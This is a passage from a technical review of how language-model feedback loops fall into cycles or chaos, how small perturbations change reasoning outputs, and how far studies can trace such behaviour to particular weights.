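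The evidence for cycles is stronger than the evidence for chaos. Jones used arithmetic that strictly bounds rounding errors to prove that two stable cycles exist at one setting. The most probable tokens in one cycle are "is" and "it", and in the other they are a blank line, "The" and "existence". The weights, prompt and temperature are identical, so the starting vector determines which cycle the loop reaches. The evidence for chaos comes from runs of limited length. Of 192 apparently chaotic settings sampled from one map, 49 settled into a cycle within 100,000 steps.

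### A repeating text with a chaotic state

In the loop with the exponent of 0.091, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token sequence for all 2,000 recorded steps, but the state never repeated. The states formed seven separate groups, which the loop visited in a fixed order while moving irregularly within each. The text therefore shows only which group the state is in. At the last position, for example, the most probable token was always a double line break, but its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without settling into a pattern.

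Jones found more cases like this when testing 1,400 temperatures with the same kind of steering. Of the 182 loops that were chaotic, 65 had an exactly repeating sequence of most probable tokens. An analyst who groups the uses of a weight by the token being written should therefore check that the activations repeat too. They don't repeat in Farid's repetition loops either, but the change there is a steady growth in the gap, not chaos.

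### What carries over to ordinary generation

J_net still describes how the network responds to a small change in its input during one forward pass. The behaviour of the whole loop is harder to transfer, because averaging embeddings preserves small differences that choosing a token would remove. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings 0 and 1, and the probability of the second rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The average embedding also rises from 0.50 to 0.51. A sampler that uses the same random number before and after the change picks the same token 99% of the time, and otherwise its choice jumps from 0 to 1.

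An average can also combine two continuations. The "is it" cycle depends on this, since the vectors it feeds back mix "it" with "there" and "is" with "'s". When only the most probable token was fed back, this cycle didn't exist at any steering strength Jones checked. Sampling would also quickly break up the seven-token sequence, because it would choose something other than the line break about three times in four.

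Making the loop more like ordinary generation changed the results considerably. Near the point where the "is it" cycle disappears, the loop stayed almost periodic for 120 steps on average. Replacing the exact average with the average of eight sampled tokens cut this to 7.8 steps. With its last 8 or 16 averaged vectors as context, Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at more than four-fifths of the temperatures tested, compared with a third when it had only one.

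Jones does not claim that ordinary generation is chaotic, and a test on 4,000 multiplication problems gave little evidence that the continuous loop predicts the quality of ordinary generation. Qwen2.5-7B answered 7.1 percentage points fewer problems correctly when the prompt's continuous loop was chaotic, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for problem difficulty.

### Small changes in a chain of thought

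Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in ordinary token feedback. They slightly altered the embeddings of a prompt and let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, continue from the original and altered versions. The model always chose the most probable token, so sampling added no randomness. In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens and differed only in their activations, where the difference sometimes shrank. Then one token changed and the runs separated abruptly. Exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly, so they couldn't estimate a reliable Lyapunov exponent and instead counted the tokens before the two texts first differed.

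They interpret the separation as a sign of chaos, but a simpler explanation could be that the altered prompt stays in the context and attention can return to it at every step. If the top candidates for one token in a hundred are close enough to tied for the alteration to change the choice, half of the pairs will separate within 69 tokens, even if no difference grows from step to step. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they limited attention to a window of intermediate length, the altered prompt passed out of reach before any token changed, and the runs never separated.

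Responses that differ in wording can also still reach the same answer. Jones ran three larger reasoning models with ordinary sampling on school maths problems and changed only how many prompts the processor handled together, which alters the rounding. Between 10% and 22% of the answers changed. All 132 changes came from problems on which at least one run had reached a length limit, while none of the 477 answers changed where both runs finished within the limits. A longer limit may not remove the effect, though, since 17% of one model's answers still changed in a smaller test that allowed longer reasoning.

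### How close the studies come to particular weights

These studies mostly describe trajectories, and none traces a behaviour to an individual weight. Wang and colleagues compare texts, and Farid's escape probabilities can be computed from the model's final scores alone.

Jaca and colleagues get closer with a formula for how much a feed-forward block enlarges a random disturbance. It multiplies the overall sizes of the block's weight matrices by measures of its activity, and it matched direct measurements well in most layers. But shuffling a matrix's entries wouldn't change its overall size, so the formula can't be used to tell one weight from another. It also describes growth in a single forward pass, not over many generated tokens.

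Jones separates the effects of larger parts of the model. If the transformer's layers are removed and x goes straight to the scoring matrix, a certain energy falls at every step, which rules out cycles and chaos. Both therefore require the layers, though this doesn't show that any particular layer is responsible. Jones also recorded 14 chaotic runs and recalculated their growth rates, taking one factor of the Jacobian from the steered model and the other from the unsteered one. Steering only the token-competition factor, Σ_p/T, raised the growth rate by 0.81 per step, while steering only J_net lowered it by 0.49, so most of the added growth came from competition between tokens.

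The steering experiments come closest to testing a single shared parameter. Adding the same vector at every position is equivalent to giving that layer an extra bias, which the model uses at every step. Small changes in the vector's strength can move the loop from one cycle to another or into chaos, so this parameter has no single effect on the long-run behaviour. The results also give little evidence of what the chosen direction represents. Steering through the neuron most specific to philosophical text made 9.9% of the tested settings chaotic, compared with 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5% for three random directions.

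Farid's repetition loops would be a good place to look for particular weights, because the text is known in advance and the gap is a smooth measure of how firmly the loop holds. An analyst could ablate one attention head during the sixth cycle only and see whether the gap falls back towards its value in the second cycle. If it does, ablating parts of that head's query and key matrices in the same way could show which weights make the loop harder to leave.
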